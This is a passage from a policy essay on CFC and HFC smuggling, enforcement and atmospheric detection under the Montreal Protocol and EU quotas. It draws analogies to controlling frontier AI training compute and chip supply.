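The evidence is less clear on whether the ban increased smuggling. Officials estimated that at least 20 million pounds, or about 9,000 tonnes, entered the country illegally in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*. Boroshok gives the same figure and blames the ban, but took the figure from an article published in July 1995, when companies could still make CFCs legally. Either smuggling hadn't grown much by 1996 or officials were repeating an old estimate.

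A tax alone created a black market in India. CFCs were legal there, but India taxed imports at 54% to protect its own producers, while neighbouring Nepal taxed them at 5%. Traders sent CFCs to Nepal and smuggled them back into India, often on handcarts. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports an estimate of 880 tonnes smuggled between early 1999 and mid-2000, equal to 12% of India's annual consumption.

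Europe's taxes on CFCs were lower than America's, but industry analysts estimated its black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, at least as large as the American one. This suggests that a ban can cause plenty of smuggling without a heavy tax. It doesn't show that a ban causes more smuggling than a tax, because European authorities were also slower to respond.

### Prosecutions

Many American smugglers broke both the tax law and the ban on unlicensed imports with the same shipment. The EPA's *PA Freon Smuggler Pleads Guilty* (1996) reports that Bruce Burrell pleaded guilty to both offences after conspiring to import more than 19,000 cylinders. The number of convictions therefore can't show which policy smugglers were trying to evade.

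In the roughly three years to January 1997, American agencies seized 1.5 million pounds of CFCs, less than a tenth of what they thought smugglers had brought in during 1996 alone. Prosecutions later increased. Between 1998 and mid-2003, courts convicted 119 defendants and imposed a total of $40 million in fines and 76 years in prison. The prison time averages less than eight months per defendant, but the Environmental Investigation Agency believes that American enforcement had become an effective deterrent by the late 1990s.

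A German company called Taifun was punished more lightly. It imported 650 tonnes of CFCs from China over three years and passed them off as recycled German military stock. CFCs cost about $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in Europe, so the gross profit could have been as much as $21 million. The director received a suspended sentence and a fine of about €230,000, roughly 1% of that potential profit.

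### How much the smuggling mattered

Smuggling weakened the American policy but didn't defeat it. Companies declared 135 million pounds in 1995. With another 20 million pounds smuggled in, the total was 155 million, still 59% less than declared sales in 1993. The American and European black markets together came to perhaps 19,000 to 29,000 tonnes a year, or 2% to 3% of annual world use in the late 1980s.

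Smuggled gas slowed the switch to substitutes, because drivers wouldn't pay about $250 to convert their air conditioning while they could refill it cheaply. Boroshok reports that by the end of 1995, owners had converted only about 5,000 of some 90 million cars. But new cars used other refrigerants, so demand for CFCs fell as the old cars wore out.

The Montreal Protocol has phased out more than 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026). Rooper (2024) cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by 2040, though scientists expect the hole over Antarctica to last a few decades longer.

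The 2% or 3% of CFCs that evaded controls did only about that share of the harm, but if the same share of AI chips evaded a training ban, it could still be enough for the largest run in the world. Two per cent of the world's frontier AI chips is about 400,000. If each were as fast as an H100, they could perform about 3.5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days at full rated speed, more than three times Sacks's figure for leading models.

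### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Some producers broke the ban years after it became worldwide. CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, breaks down slowly in the atmosphere. Once production stopped, its concentration should have fallen at a fairly predictable rate. According to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*, researchers reported in 2018 that the fall had slowed since 2013, which suggested that someone was making new CFC-11.

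Air samples from nearby countries helped researchers find the source. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, combined frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with simulations of how air carries the gas to estimate how much came from eastern China. According to Science News, the region emitted about 15,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2017 and 5,000 in 2019.

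The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production after the first findings, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. NOAA (2021), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, found that global emissions fell between 2018 and 2019 by about as much as they had risen between 2012 and 2017. The drop avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

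The scientists didn't need China's permission to measure air in Korea and Japan. But the first warning was published about six years after the rise began, and a delay that long would be far too late for a secret training run. Stephen Montzka, who led the 2018 study, also said "we got lucky this time", because the monitoring stations happened to be in useful places.

### Smuggling under European quotas

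Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many uses. They don't destroy ozone, but they warm the climate, so since 2015 the European Union has limited them with a shrinking quota. Their average price rose by roughly 950% to 1,350% between 2014 and 2025, and smuggling rose too.

In 2025, undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency found Italian sellers offering R404A, a common refrigerant, at €38 a kilogram, less than half the usual trade price of €80. The quota needed to import a kilogram legally cost about €62, so an importer who ignored the quota could save more than the smugglers' selling price.

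The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that illegal HFCs equalled more than 16% of the 2018 quota. In 2022 the industry, which loses sales to smugglers, estimated that up to 30% of the market was illegal. Reported seizures rose from about 250 tonnes in 2023 to 670 tonnes in 2024, which could mean more smuggling, better policing or both. The quota will fall by nearly half in 2027. As with the permits for training compute described earlier, a tighter cap will make evasion more rewarding unless demand also falls.

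Smugglers are labelling new HFCs as reclaimed gas, as they did with CFCs thirty years ago. They also bring HFCs into the EU through countries with weaker checks, such as Bulgaria and Romania, and resell them across the bloc. Later sellers don't have to show that the gas was imported under a quota. Records of AI chips would have the same weakness if they stopped at the first buyer.

The EU has designed a system that lets customs officers check an importer's quota in real time, but in February 2026 Belgium may have been the only country using it for these gases. The Environmental Investigation Agency also recommends banning new equipment that uses HFCs early, so that demand falls before supply does.

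### Which of these advantages AI training has

CFC production was concentrated in a few companies, which made it easier to control. In 1995 the 20 largest payers of American environmental excise taxes paid 77% of the tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated, because TSMC makes almost all of them. CFC smugglers could buy from factories in Russia and China, while an AI developer would struggle to find a second source of equally good chips. But a developer can use smuggled chips for years, whereas a CFC smuggler had to keep bringing in cylinders.

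Good substitutes helped even more. DuPont and other producers could sell replacements for CFCs, which gave them a reason to support the phase-out and complain about smugglers. Drivers cared only whether their cars stayed cool. Smaller AI models are an adequate substitute for many customers, but not for a developer that wants a more capable model than its rivals have. A safer way to train equally capable models would be closer to a CFC replacement, but nobody has a method they can show to be safe.

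Rich countries also paid poorer ones to give up CFCs. A fund set up under the Montreal Protocol paid China to close its CFC plants by 2007 instead of 2010. By early 1999 rich countries had contributed more than $847 million to the fund, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every eight days in the third quarter of 2026. Paying countries to give up frontier training would probably cost far more. Governments could instead offer those countries access to approved models, but no such arrangement exists.

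Training runs have no equivalent of the air samples from Korea and Japan. Satellites can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing, and inspectors can install meters and probes only if the host country lets them in. Without that access, foreign governments would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and what they could infer from released models.
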